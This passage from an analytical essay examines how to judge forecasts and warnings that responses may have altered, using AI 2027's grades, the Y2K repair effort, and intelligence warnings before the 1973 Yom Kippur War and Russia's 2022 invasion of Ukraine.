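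Climate researchers have had a similar argument about RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, no climate policy and a large expansion of coal. Many studies used it as "business as usual". Critics say coal use on that scale was never likely, so emissions below the scenario are poor evidence that climate policy worked. Defenders point out that total emissions stayed close to the scenario in its early years, and that it remains useful for studying severe warming. Cheap solar power makes it particularly hard to estimate what emissions would have been without climate warnings. Governments subsidized solar panels when they were expensive, partly because of those warnings, but people now also buy them because they are cheap.

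### Three questions to ask of a projection

Before calling a projection a failure, a reader should check whether the paper stated the condition the projection depended on, whether it included a run with a response, and whether its baseline was plausible.

Forecasters have to record a projection's condition before the outcome is known and specify whose response it excludes. An epidemic with no government measures is very different from one in which nobody changes their behaviour, which is what Report 9 and the CDC's projection both assumed. Putting the condition in the same sentence as the number helps, because people often quote only that sentence.

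Once people have acted, critics can score a model run that assumed a response, provided that the assumed response resembles the real one and the projection is fairly precise. A range of 5,600 to 120,000 deaths is so wide that an outcome within it would have been only a modest success for the modellers.

A baseline's plausibility matters most when someone uses the baseline to estimate averted harm. An unlikely baseline can still show planners how bad things could get. But it can't stand in for what would have happened if nobody had responded to the warning unless it includes what people would have done anyway.

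### AI 2027 and its grades

The questions are harder to apply to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which presents its forecast as a story. In it, a leading company automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown".

AI 2027 attached no condition to its forecast. Its authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation, so it is a prediction rather than a warning. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because the possible dates extend much further after 2027 than before it. If artificial general intelligence does not arrive in 2027, that would count against the scenario's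 schedule but would be only weak evidence against its authors' beliefs.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is the nearest thing to a projection that includes a response. It is meant to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. But it is a story about one possible response, so it can't show how much delay a given policy would cause.

Events have started to test whether the baseline was plausible. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened by the end of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored the pace of progress on each measure as a fraction of the scenario's pace, and put overall progress at about 65%.

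Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The authors judged that most of the events they described were on pace, but they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and put the actual lead at two months at most.

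The overall grade also depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They preferred the lower, category-based result because they considered computing power less central. The result for time horizon depends on which curve is used for comparison. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of their model's central curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

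Later grades were higher. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that new data suggested a grade of about 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. Part of the increase may come from their dropping some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow. But dropping the late-2025 predictions about computing power probably lowered the grade. They also acknowledged clear misses. In the scenario China consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had not risen.

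People outside the project disagree about whether AI progress is slower or faster than AI 2027 projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses OpenAI's internal data on how its staff use AI. In that data, the length of real tasks that the systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 projects. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The investigation found models improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was speeding up the research. Mowshowitz describes this as several months ahead of AI 2027.

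These findings don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns how well AI handles messy office work at OpenAI and the other concerns how fast new models improve at Anthropic. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The scenario assumes that faster research soon produces systems that can do nearly everything, so its accuracy depends on whether progress on messy office work catches up with progress in new models.

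The danger the scenario describes could still arrive even if the pace is below 1. At 65% of the pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. On their account the harm is late, which is one possible explanation for any uneventful outcome. The grades cover only the early part of the scenario, so we can't tell from them whether the harm will come at all.

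### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues also changed what they were forecasting. Their earlier documents had implied that their dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had in practice assumed there would be none. They decided to make future forecasts conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

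This makes the condition explicit, but it also makes the forecasts harder to score. Halstead gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 there will be an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If one exists by then, he scores 0.4² = 0.16, and any slowdown only makes the forecast look better. If none exists and nobody slowed down, he scores 0.6² = 0.36. If none exists and somebody did slow down, the condition failed and he gets no score. The condition therefore removes only cases in which he would have looked wrong.

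That matters because laboratories paused some of their work in 2026 over safety concerns, so the condition, read strictly, has already failed. A sensible reading would excuse only as much delay as the pauses could have caused, and a pause of a few weeks can't explain why a system is three years late.

The condition is also ambiguous when a company pauses because it can't control its own models. The pause could count as a choice to slow down, or as a technical obstacle, in which case development is still going as fast as feasible. Halstead himself thinks alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, may be what holds back an automated coder. The forecasters would need to decide how to treat such pauses before the dates arrive.

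The grades for 2025 are easier to interpret than later ones will be, because they cover a period before these pauses. If AI is moving at 60% of the scenario's pace in 2027, that number alone will not show whether the technology was slow or restraint succeeded. The authors also have a stake in the answer. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, says they published proposals for American regulation in August 2026 and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. If governments adopt such proposals, the group's forecasts will become harder to test.

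Forecasts that account for a policy response would help. Lifland and colleagues have extended their model to estimate the effect of policies that limit the computing power available for AI, so they could publish two dates for the same milestone, one without restraint and one under a specified policy. Ferguson and colleagues did something similar when they published runs with and without distancing. If governments adopted the policy, critics could score the second date.

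In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that he would be surprised, but not shocked, if "we do nothing to slow down" and nothing close to such a system exists by the end of 2028. If no such system exists by then, that will count against his forecast if development has continued without serious restraint, but much less if governments have halted large training runs for a year.

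## Y2K: comparing countries that prepared with countries that did not

Every country faced the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, on the same day, but some prepared far more thoroughly than others. This allows a comparison that a single epidemic or AI forecast does not. We can apply the first of the five tests, which is whether those who did not respond suffered. Few of them suffered much, and people still disagree about what that means.

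### The fault and the first warnings

Many computer programs recorded a year by its last two digits. The historian Zachary Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it gets the right answer:

99 − 50 = 49.

In 2000 it gets

00 − 50 = −50.

A program that got such a result might keep running anyway, save the wrong number in its records, or stop working. Loeb notes that it was almost impossible to predict which.

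Some errors appeared years before 2000 because programs also handle future dates. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) repeats a story that the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a 104-year-old American woman received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because the records gave her birth year as "88".

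In the 1960s, programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, which was expensive. American data standards then adopted the practice. In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first known warning, advising people who used two-digit years to exercise "extreme caution". In 1979 he wrote more plainly that a program using them might "fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". Few organisations took the problem seriously until the mid-1990s, by which time a complete repair was no longer cheap.

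### The response

By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems would keep working. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, put total American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Some consultants' estimates were considerably higher. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives the federal government's share as $8.5 billion.

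Early official forecasts were pessimistic. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thought significant short-term economic damage was likely, though it stressed the uncertainty. By November 1999 Brown and Campbell expected no more than a "transient effect" on American growth. Their forecast, which took the repairs into account, proved right.

John Koskinen, who chaired the president's council, said shortly after January 1, 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work in the previous two years. The calm New Year could not confirm his claim about what would have happened without that work. According to the Senate committee, hundreds of faults occurred, but none caused serious disruption. For example, some Medicare payments arrived late, and some credit cards were charged twice.

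### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but that most of the spending was unnecessary. His main evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs were inadequate. Quiggin says Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year, but nothing serious happened in those countries.

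At least one forecast about unprepared countries was specific enough to check. Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely* reported that the consultancy Gartner expected up to two-thirds of businesses in some countries to suffer at least one significant failure of a critical system. The incidents reported after the date change were far below that level.

Small firms in the United States provide similar evidence. Surveys had found many of the more than 23 million unready, but few reported any trouble. The president's council explained that firms rarely report a fault they can fix quickly, and that over 70% of companies in surveys had already had Y2K faults before 1 January 2000, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin concludes that most small firms had successfully used "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear. He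 thinks this would have worked for most systems in large organisations too.

Quiggin also argues that people could have known this before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new year early. An earlier version of his article (2004) cites Gartner's estimate that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January and 55% during the rest of 2000. By that estimate, there would be about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. He had already published his doubts in an Australian newspaper in September 1999.

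But the failures of 1999 were not a representative sample of Y2K failures. An accounting program may have to process dates in 2000 months early, while a factory controller that reads the date from its own clock reaches 2000 only at midnight on 31 December. The small number of failures in 1999 was therefore good evidence about accounting programs but much weaker evidence about power stations. Some systems did fail that year, and Thomas cites a report from London that card machines failed in December and delayed thousands of retailers and customers.

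Quiggin attributes the overspending to incentives. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if something broke. It was safe to argue for repairing everything, because the manager could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The threat of lawsuits added to the pressure to repair everything, especially in the United States, where juries had little sympathy for companies that knowingly left a risk in place. Afterwards, nobody sued or blamed the organisations that had spent too much.

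Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years in the 1990s and defends the repair effort, gives an example that supports Quiggin. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which pushed customers into needless upgrades. But managers would have had the same incentives if the danger had been grave. The incentives make overspending likely, but we can't tell from them how much of the spending was excessive.

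Quiggin recommended vigorous repairs to the few systems that had to work continuously, and watchfulness elsewhere. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, he agreed with programmers from large organisations that the work on their date-dependent systems had been important and successful. But he had also served on the board of an organisation that mainly produced reports, where he saw staff told to check the microwave ovens.

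### The Senate committee's reply

The Senate committee had pressed for repairs since April 1998, so it was partly judging its own work in its final report of 29 February 2000. The report called the spending justified but admitted that the scarcity of problems abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations.

One explanation was that foreign organisations did more than outsiders realised in the last two months of 1999. They could work quickly because they reused tools and test results from countries that had started earlier. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, reported that repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and only a few cents by the end. Early starters also had to search power plants and telephone systems for chips that used dates, and latecomers could learn from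 them where the few serious risks were.

The center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of about 160 to 1. If the price of repairing a line of code fell from $1.50 to three cents, a ratio of 50 to 1, a late start could explain much of the gap. However, that drop in price applied to software, not to every kind of repair.

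Quiggin replied by asking how latecomers could rely on work done elsewhere if safety really required people to check vast numbers of individual devices. And if they could, he asked, why didn't Australia wait too? In his first question, he overlooked that every owner of a controller could learn something from a test of the same model, though such tests gave a company no information about programs it wrote itself. His second question is a reasonable criticism of Australian policy, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools and run the first tests.

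The committee also found that many countries and organisations had set their computers' clocks back, which avoided the year "00" for a while but did not fix the fault. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby over the New Year. These measures show that supposedly unprepared countries did respond. They also support Quiggin's case, because they were cheap and they worked, and because keeping staff ready to repair whatever breaks is a careful form of fix on failure.

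Another explanation, which the committee acknowledged, was that outsiders knew little about how far other countries had automated their electricity and telephone networks. That explains why their forecasts for those countries were poor but doesn't justify how confident they were. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, national coordinators almost always predicted the outcome in their own countries better than outside organisations did, but many outsiders had dismissed the coordinators' statements as self-serving.

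Finally, the committee argued that countries had underreported their failures. On the official international website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. The committee compiled its own list, which it could not verify. In Italy, computer systems failed at courthouses in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its data for 1999. More than 15% of small businesses in France had malfunctions. In Russia, a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating.

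Some Y2K problems did occur in countries that did little to prepare. But underreporting can't explain why the more alarming forecasts failed, because no government could have hidden a national blackout. Australia, Britain and Canada, which had all prepared extensively, were also among the 32 countries where problems were underreported.

Defenders of the spending add that the United States had more to lose because it had about a quarter of the world's computers. Quiggin accepts that very poor countries may have escaped because they had few computers, but he calls the argument absurd for Italy. He also argues that less advanced countries should have suffered more, since they relied more on old software. A 2009 Slate article points out that spending differed less than critics suggest, because experts thought that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person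 as the United States.

### Which parts of the warning were right

The Y2K warning combined several claims, some more accurate than others. The most frightening was about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government figure of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. For that number of systems, the earlier rate would mean 140 to 210 million failures and the later rate about 70,000.

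This part of the warning therefore overstated the risk, and investigators had found that out before the date arrived. Quiggin says one reason the true rate was so low is that changing a battery can reset a device's date, so a machine that depended on the correct date would have broken down long before 2000. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, even when a chip did fail, the machine often kept running and just made a wrong entry in a log.

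People learned that the rate was low partly by testing, so the tests were not wasted. The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers in its factories. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had faults. Kraft considered all its controllers critical, because if it could not be sure that food had been cooked properly, it would have to stop the production line and destroy the food.

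The faults in business software were real. In 1997 Chrysler closed one of its assembly plants and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the clocks that recorded workers' hours failed. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer from early 2000, describes something close to a controlled experiment, in which one American state left three computers unrepaired and all three shut down on 1 January. The explainer doesn't name the state, so the story is hard to check.

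The Senate committee's list contains better comparisons, between users of the same software. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had not upgraded its accounting program. These cases avoid the main difficulty in comparing Italy with the United States, because only the response differed. They are good evidence that the repairs worked, and they suggest that a typical failure was a nuisance that a firm could fix afterwards.

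Some repairs caused new problems. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended to fix Y2K faults put incorrect data on utility bills, and 20,000 customers received correct bills a month late. A full account of the averted harm would have to subtract such damage.

The remaining claim was that many small failures at once would set off a chain reaction through electricity, telephones and banking, but no chain reaction occurred. The International Y2K Cooperation Center attributes this partly to operators' experience in keeping services running through technical faults. However, those operators faced only a few faults in networks that others had largely repaired, so we don't know how they would have coped with many faults in unrepaired networks.

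### What the comparison cannot settle

Italy at least partly repaired its critical systems. Comparing it with the United States therefore tests whether the additional American spending was useful, but cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. The comparison gives some support to Quiggin's view that a cheaper programme would have been enough, but does not support the popular belief that the bug was a hoax.

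Preparations in one country also affected others. Foreign firms used software that American companies had repaired, and multinational corporations fixed their plants abroad and pressed local suppliers to prepare. The calm in one country may therefore have been partly a result of precautions taken in another, in which case a simple comparison understates what those precautions achieved.

Fix on failure may have worked because few people needed it at the same time. A small firm that found a fault in January 2000 could hire a programmer because the large firms had finished their repairs. If everyone had waited, they might all have needed a programmer in the same week. Quiggin would reply that failures were spread over many months, which is plausible for accounting but less so for equipment that reads the current date.

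Estimates of the waste differ widely. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers* reports that the research firm IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and concluded that the United States had overspent by up to $41 billion, about 31% of the $134 billion IDC thought the country had spent. IDC judged what would have happened with less preparation from Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which relied less on computers, so its figure may be too high. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on Y2K committees, told Slate that 80% to 90% of the money was well spent, though he was guessing. Quiggin's "most" implies that less than half was well spent.

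Nobody has done the study that might narrow this range. Investigators in 2000 could have taken a sample of repaired programs, restored the old versions on spare machines and counted how many failed and how badly. That would have given a direct estimate of at least part of the averted harm. Quiggin complains that Australia's report on an estimated A$12 billion of spending was 17 pages long and had no analysis of costs and benefits.

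### Y2K as an analogy for AI

Loeb calls Y2K a challenge "successfully met", but he doesn't think we can learn from it whether AI will end the world. He draws a lesson about dependence instead. By 1999, even people who never used a computer depended on computers for electricity, telephones and banking. They also depended on choices programmers had made decades earlier to save money. Loeb expects that people who refuse to use AI will similarly come to depend on it as companies build it into finance, telecommunications and the oil and gas industries. He recommends paying attention to technical standards that look harmless today.

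Y2K is a good analogy for ordinary defects in widely used AI systems. If banks and power companies rely on the same faulty model, they may all have to replace it at once, and they will first have to find out where they use it. Before Y2K, the US Department of Defense did not know how many critical systems it had.

The analogy is much weaker for deliberate misuse of AI or loss of control over it, partly because those dangers have no fixed date. The International Y2K Cooperation Center credits the immovable deadline with giving the work urgency. The deadline also made the dispute easier to judge, because although some faults could appear later in 2000, within a year or so few people could still argue that the disaster was merely late. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe without giving a date can keep repeating the warning indefinitely.

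Engineers also knew how to repair a two-digit date. Brown and Campbell described Y2K as an error "that can be tested and corrected", and Chrysler could test for it by moving a clock forward. AI developers have no equivalent test for how a more capable system will behave, and researchers have not agreed on how to repair a system that pursues the wrong goals. The results of spending $100 billion on Y2K are therefore a poor guide to what the same sum would achieve for AI safety.

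Y2K also had no adversary looking for another way in after each fix, whereas a criminal who finds one AI model well protected may try another. The Senate committee recognised this difference in 2000, when it named hacking, cyber theft and information warfare as the next major challenge. Success against such threats is harder to establish, because a quiet year may mean either that the defences held or that the attackers have not yet found a way around them.

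Quiggin's point about incentives may not apply to AI either. Managers could overprepare for Y2K without being blamed, partly because other companies were paying for similar repairs. An AI developer that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Officials and researchers who warn about AI may still escape blame for excessive caution, but companies that act on their warnings often lose money immediately.

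## Case studies of intelligence warnings

The Y2K deadline would have arrived whatever anyone did. A general planning an attack can watch the other side prepare, then choose another day or give up. Intelligence officers therefore met the problem of the self-defeating warning early, and scholars of surprise attack have studied it since at least the 1970s.

### An adversary who can change plans

*Warning Intelligence* (1987), by Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, says that "a non-event attracts no attention." People remember disasters such as Pearl Harbor, but they can rarely prove that a good forecast helped a country avoid one.

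A correct warning can look false when the attacker changes the date. Commanders postpone attacks because of bad weather or late supplies, or because they learn that the date has leaked. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute. According to Grabo, some of the warnings of this attack came from the deputy head of German military intelligence and were valid when he gave them. But they seemed false each time nothing happened, and when the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces.

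Michael Handel, a strategy scholar who wrote extensively on surprise attack after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, called a related problem the "self-negating prophecy". News of a coming attack leads the defender to mobilise, which leads the attacker to delay or cancel. Afterwards the defender can't tell whether it needed to mobilise.

Warnings that prevent attacks distort the historical record because they look like false alarms. Suppose intelligence officers correctly detect 20 planned attacks. Leaders believe ten of the warnings and prepare, and the adversary calls off eight of those attacks. Leaders ignore the other ten warnings, and all of those attacks go ahead. A historian who sees only the outcomes will conclude that eight of the ten warnings leaders believed were false, and that all ten they ignored were correct. The leaders will seem to have had terrible judgment, even though all 20 warnings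 were correct.

Grabo also points out that mobilisation is expensive, alarms the public, and may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Yet a small probability of attack can justify it. She thinks that even an estimated 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. If leaders always acted on accurate 10% warnings, nine in ten alerts would be followed by no attack, even if the alerts had no effect on the enemy.

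Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, advised vulnerable states such as Israel to mobilise when in doubt, even at very high cost. He also wanted them to develop detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, including the behaviour of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilisation in more than one enemy country. Such criteria can help before an attack but are less useful for judging an alarm afterwards, because an adversary who seriously prepared to attack and then changed his mind would have produced the same signs as one who attacked.

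### Israel in 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and by late 1972 its leaders were debating whether Egypt would fight to get it back. Military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter the Israeli air force and strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the conception". In a discussion published in Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, partly disagreed. He thought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would start a "small war" in coordination with Syria, though he didn't expect fighting along the whole Suez Canal.

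The reports became more alarming in the spring of 1973, and on 18 April prime minister Golda Meir discussed them with senior ministers and officers at her home. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the danger more seriously. The army began an alert known as Blue-White, and no attack came. Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), by a retired Greek air force intelligence officer, says the mobilisation cost millions, embarrassed Israel's leaders and damaged the credibility of later warnings. It describes another mobilisation within months as "institutionally intolerable".

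By early October Egypt and Syria had massed troops on Israel's borders, King Hussein of Jordan had warned Meir in person, and the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. Five of military intelligence's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders did not know that. The official estimate they saw still rated the likelihood of war as "low" 24 hours before it began, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*.

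*Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even 2019) describes how Elazar, in case the estimate was wrong, put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front line. But Israel depended on its reserves, who were still at home. That night Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who was spying for Israel, told Zamir in London that the attack would come the next day. His warning reached Israel at four in the morning, ten hours before the start of a war in which more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died.

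The quiet spring probably reduced the credibility of people who had called for an alert and raised that of Zeira, who had thought war unlikely. Neither change was justified. If Egypt had cancelled an attack because Israel was ready, the lack of an attack was no evidence for Zeira's view. Even if Egypt had never intended to attack in May, that was little evidence about what it would do in October. The spring alert was only one reason for the delay in October. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that Israeli decision-makers also feared that mobilising would encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would damage the Israeli economy.

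*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, a later study based on records of Israeli meetings, argues that the steps Israel took that spring were for the medium and long term and made no difference in the short term. It also connects the call-up of reserves to the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem rather than to fear of war. On this view, leaders were worried because Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft had arrived in Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for war. If that is right, the quiet months that followed may have revived an assumption that the aircraft had given analysts good reason to abandon.

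Egyptian officers could see reserves reporting for duty but not why, so a call-up for a parade could have deterred them as effectively as one for an alert. If it did, the spring was quiet for a reason unrelated to the warning, and neither the people who gave the warning nor those who dismissed it would deserve any credit.

Accounts still differ on whether Egypt meant to attack that spring. Sadat wrote in his 1978 memoir, *In Search of Identity*, that he had no intention of starting a war in May and had staged the preparations to make Israel mobilise at great expense. He had a motive to say this, since bluffing would look better than backing down. Other accounts hold that he seriously considered attacking in May but postponed, partly because Syria was not ready. In neither version was the Israeli alert the main reason Egypt did not attack, so the best-known example of a self-negating prophecy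 may not have been self-negating.

An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the trauma of the 1973 war taught Israeli officials to treat every major threat as existential, which led them to misjudge Iran before the war that began in February 2026. The article calls its findings about 2026 provisional. Its evidence includes Benjamin Netanyahu's 1992 warning that Iran would have a nuclear capability within three to five years, and the similar warnings he has made since. The dates were wrong, but that alone doesn't show that the threat was exaggerated. Sanctions, sabotage and the 2015 nuclear agreement may all have delayed Iran's programme, and some governments supported those measures because of such warnings.

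### Ukraine in 2022

The American and British warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine contrast with self-defeating warnings because the attack went ahead. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Abdalla, Davies and colleagues, 2022) describes how the evidence accumulated. In December 2021 American officials believed that Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and could deploy up to 175,000. Units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise stayed there with large stocks of ammunition. American officials also worried about the distribution of medical supplies, which an army has less reason to move for an exercise. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that the Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February.

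Russia's intentions were harder to judge. In December the White House said that Vladimir Putin had not yet decided to invade. Less than a week before the attack, President Biden first said he was "convinced" that Putin had made the decision. France and Germany remained doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, said afterwards that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to be rescued. One of President Zelensky's own intelligence advisers believed until the day of the invasion that Putin was bluffing, partly because Russia had not ordered some tactical preparations that Ukrainians considered essential.

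Earlier failures also made the Americans less credible. Ikani cites the false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction two decades earlier and the American surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021.

Handel had described the French line of reasoning long before. In *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz (2024) calls this reasoning "Handel's risk paradox". The riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes for the attacker. Wirtz uses the paradox to explain why Israeli officers dismissed what was reportedly a copy of Hamas's invasion plan more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. They thought Hamas was incapable of carrying out the plan, which would have been true if the Israeli army had been alert.

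If Putin had called off the invasion at the last moment, Burkhard's argument would have looked wise, because the cost was monstrous and a rational leader might have been expected to see that. The American warning would have been remembered as a false alarm, like the one about Iraq, even though the intelligence would have been the same. The Americans were proved right partly because their warning failed to deter Russia.

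American officials' forecast that Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's military relatively quickly is harder to judge. This did not happen, but Abdalla and colleagues think it would be unfair to call the forecast an intelligence failure, because the United States and Britain quickly strengthened Ukraine's defences, which made a significant difference. They ask whether an estimate was wrong if it prompted the action that averted the event, and answer "No." That answer is too quick, because the aid may have prevented a likely defeat, but there are other possible explanations. Abdalla and colleagues also think Russia probably made grave planning errors, and analysts may have underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight. Kyiv's survival is consistent with each explanation, so defending the estimate requires evidence that the city would probably have fallen without the aid.

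The United States also published intelligence about what Russia might do next, including some in which it had only low or medium confidence. An official explained that it was more important to get ahead of Putin "before they do something" than to have solid intelligence. Officials who publish a warning for this reason want it to prevent what it predicts, but outsiders would then be unable to check whether it was right. Abdalla and colleagues worry that releasing weak assessments will reduce the trust people gained from accurate ones.

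### Grading a warning

These cases show why "success" and "failure" are poor labels for a warning. Ikani instead uses five grades, from full success to complete failure, on each of three dimensions. The analytical dimension is how accurately and early analysts understood the threat. The process dimension is whether their warning reached the people who needed it. The political dimension is how decision-makers received it. They do not have to follow a warning, but they have to take it seriously and may dismiss it only on its merits.

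By this standard the US warning about Ukraine was a success even though the invasion went ahead, because the Biden administration received an accurate warning, accepted it and had time to consider its options. Ikani doesn't grade the other three warnings in this table, but her definitions suggest roughly these results:

| Warning | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, spring 1973 | Depends on Egypt's intentions | Success | Success |
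| Israel, October 1973 | Significant failure | Significant failure | Moderate |
| United States, Ukraine 2022 | Full success | Full success | Full success |
| France, Ukraine 2022 | Significant failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Some of these grades are debatable. France received its allies' warnings in good time, so its process grade is high. Its political grade depends on why it rejected them. Distrust of the Americans because of Iraq was a poor reason, while the expected toll of a conquest was a reasonable argument that turned out to be wrong.

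The typology is most useful for the first row, because it confines the uncertainty to one column. Whatever Egypt was planning, the warning of spring 1973 reached the prime minister, and she and her colleagues considered it. The typology can't settle whether the analysis was accurate, because that depends on Egypt's intentions. Ikani quotes an earlier writer's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", but a warning that appears to be a false alarm may also be one.

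*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2024), a collection of 16 short studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, divides responsibility for failures between intelligence services and policymakers. According to Proctor's 2025 review of the book, in a Type A failure the intelligence service doesn't detect a threat or doesn't communicate it. In a Type B failure it gives the warning and policymakers don't act. The failure in October 1973 was mainly Type A, because the official estimate was wrong until the last day. The French failure in 2022 was also closer to Type A, because France's own services doubted that Russia would attack. The American warning was neither type, since the intelligence services detected and communicated the threat and policymakers acted on it.

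People can still disagree about which type a failure was. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites scholars who believe that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War and that leaders failed to recognise it. But Grabo, who worked on warning for most of the Cold War, says the North Korean attack of June 1950 took the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Intelligence officials and policymakers both have an interest in the answer, because it decides who takes the blame.

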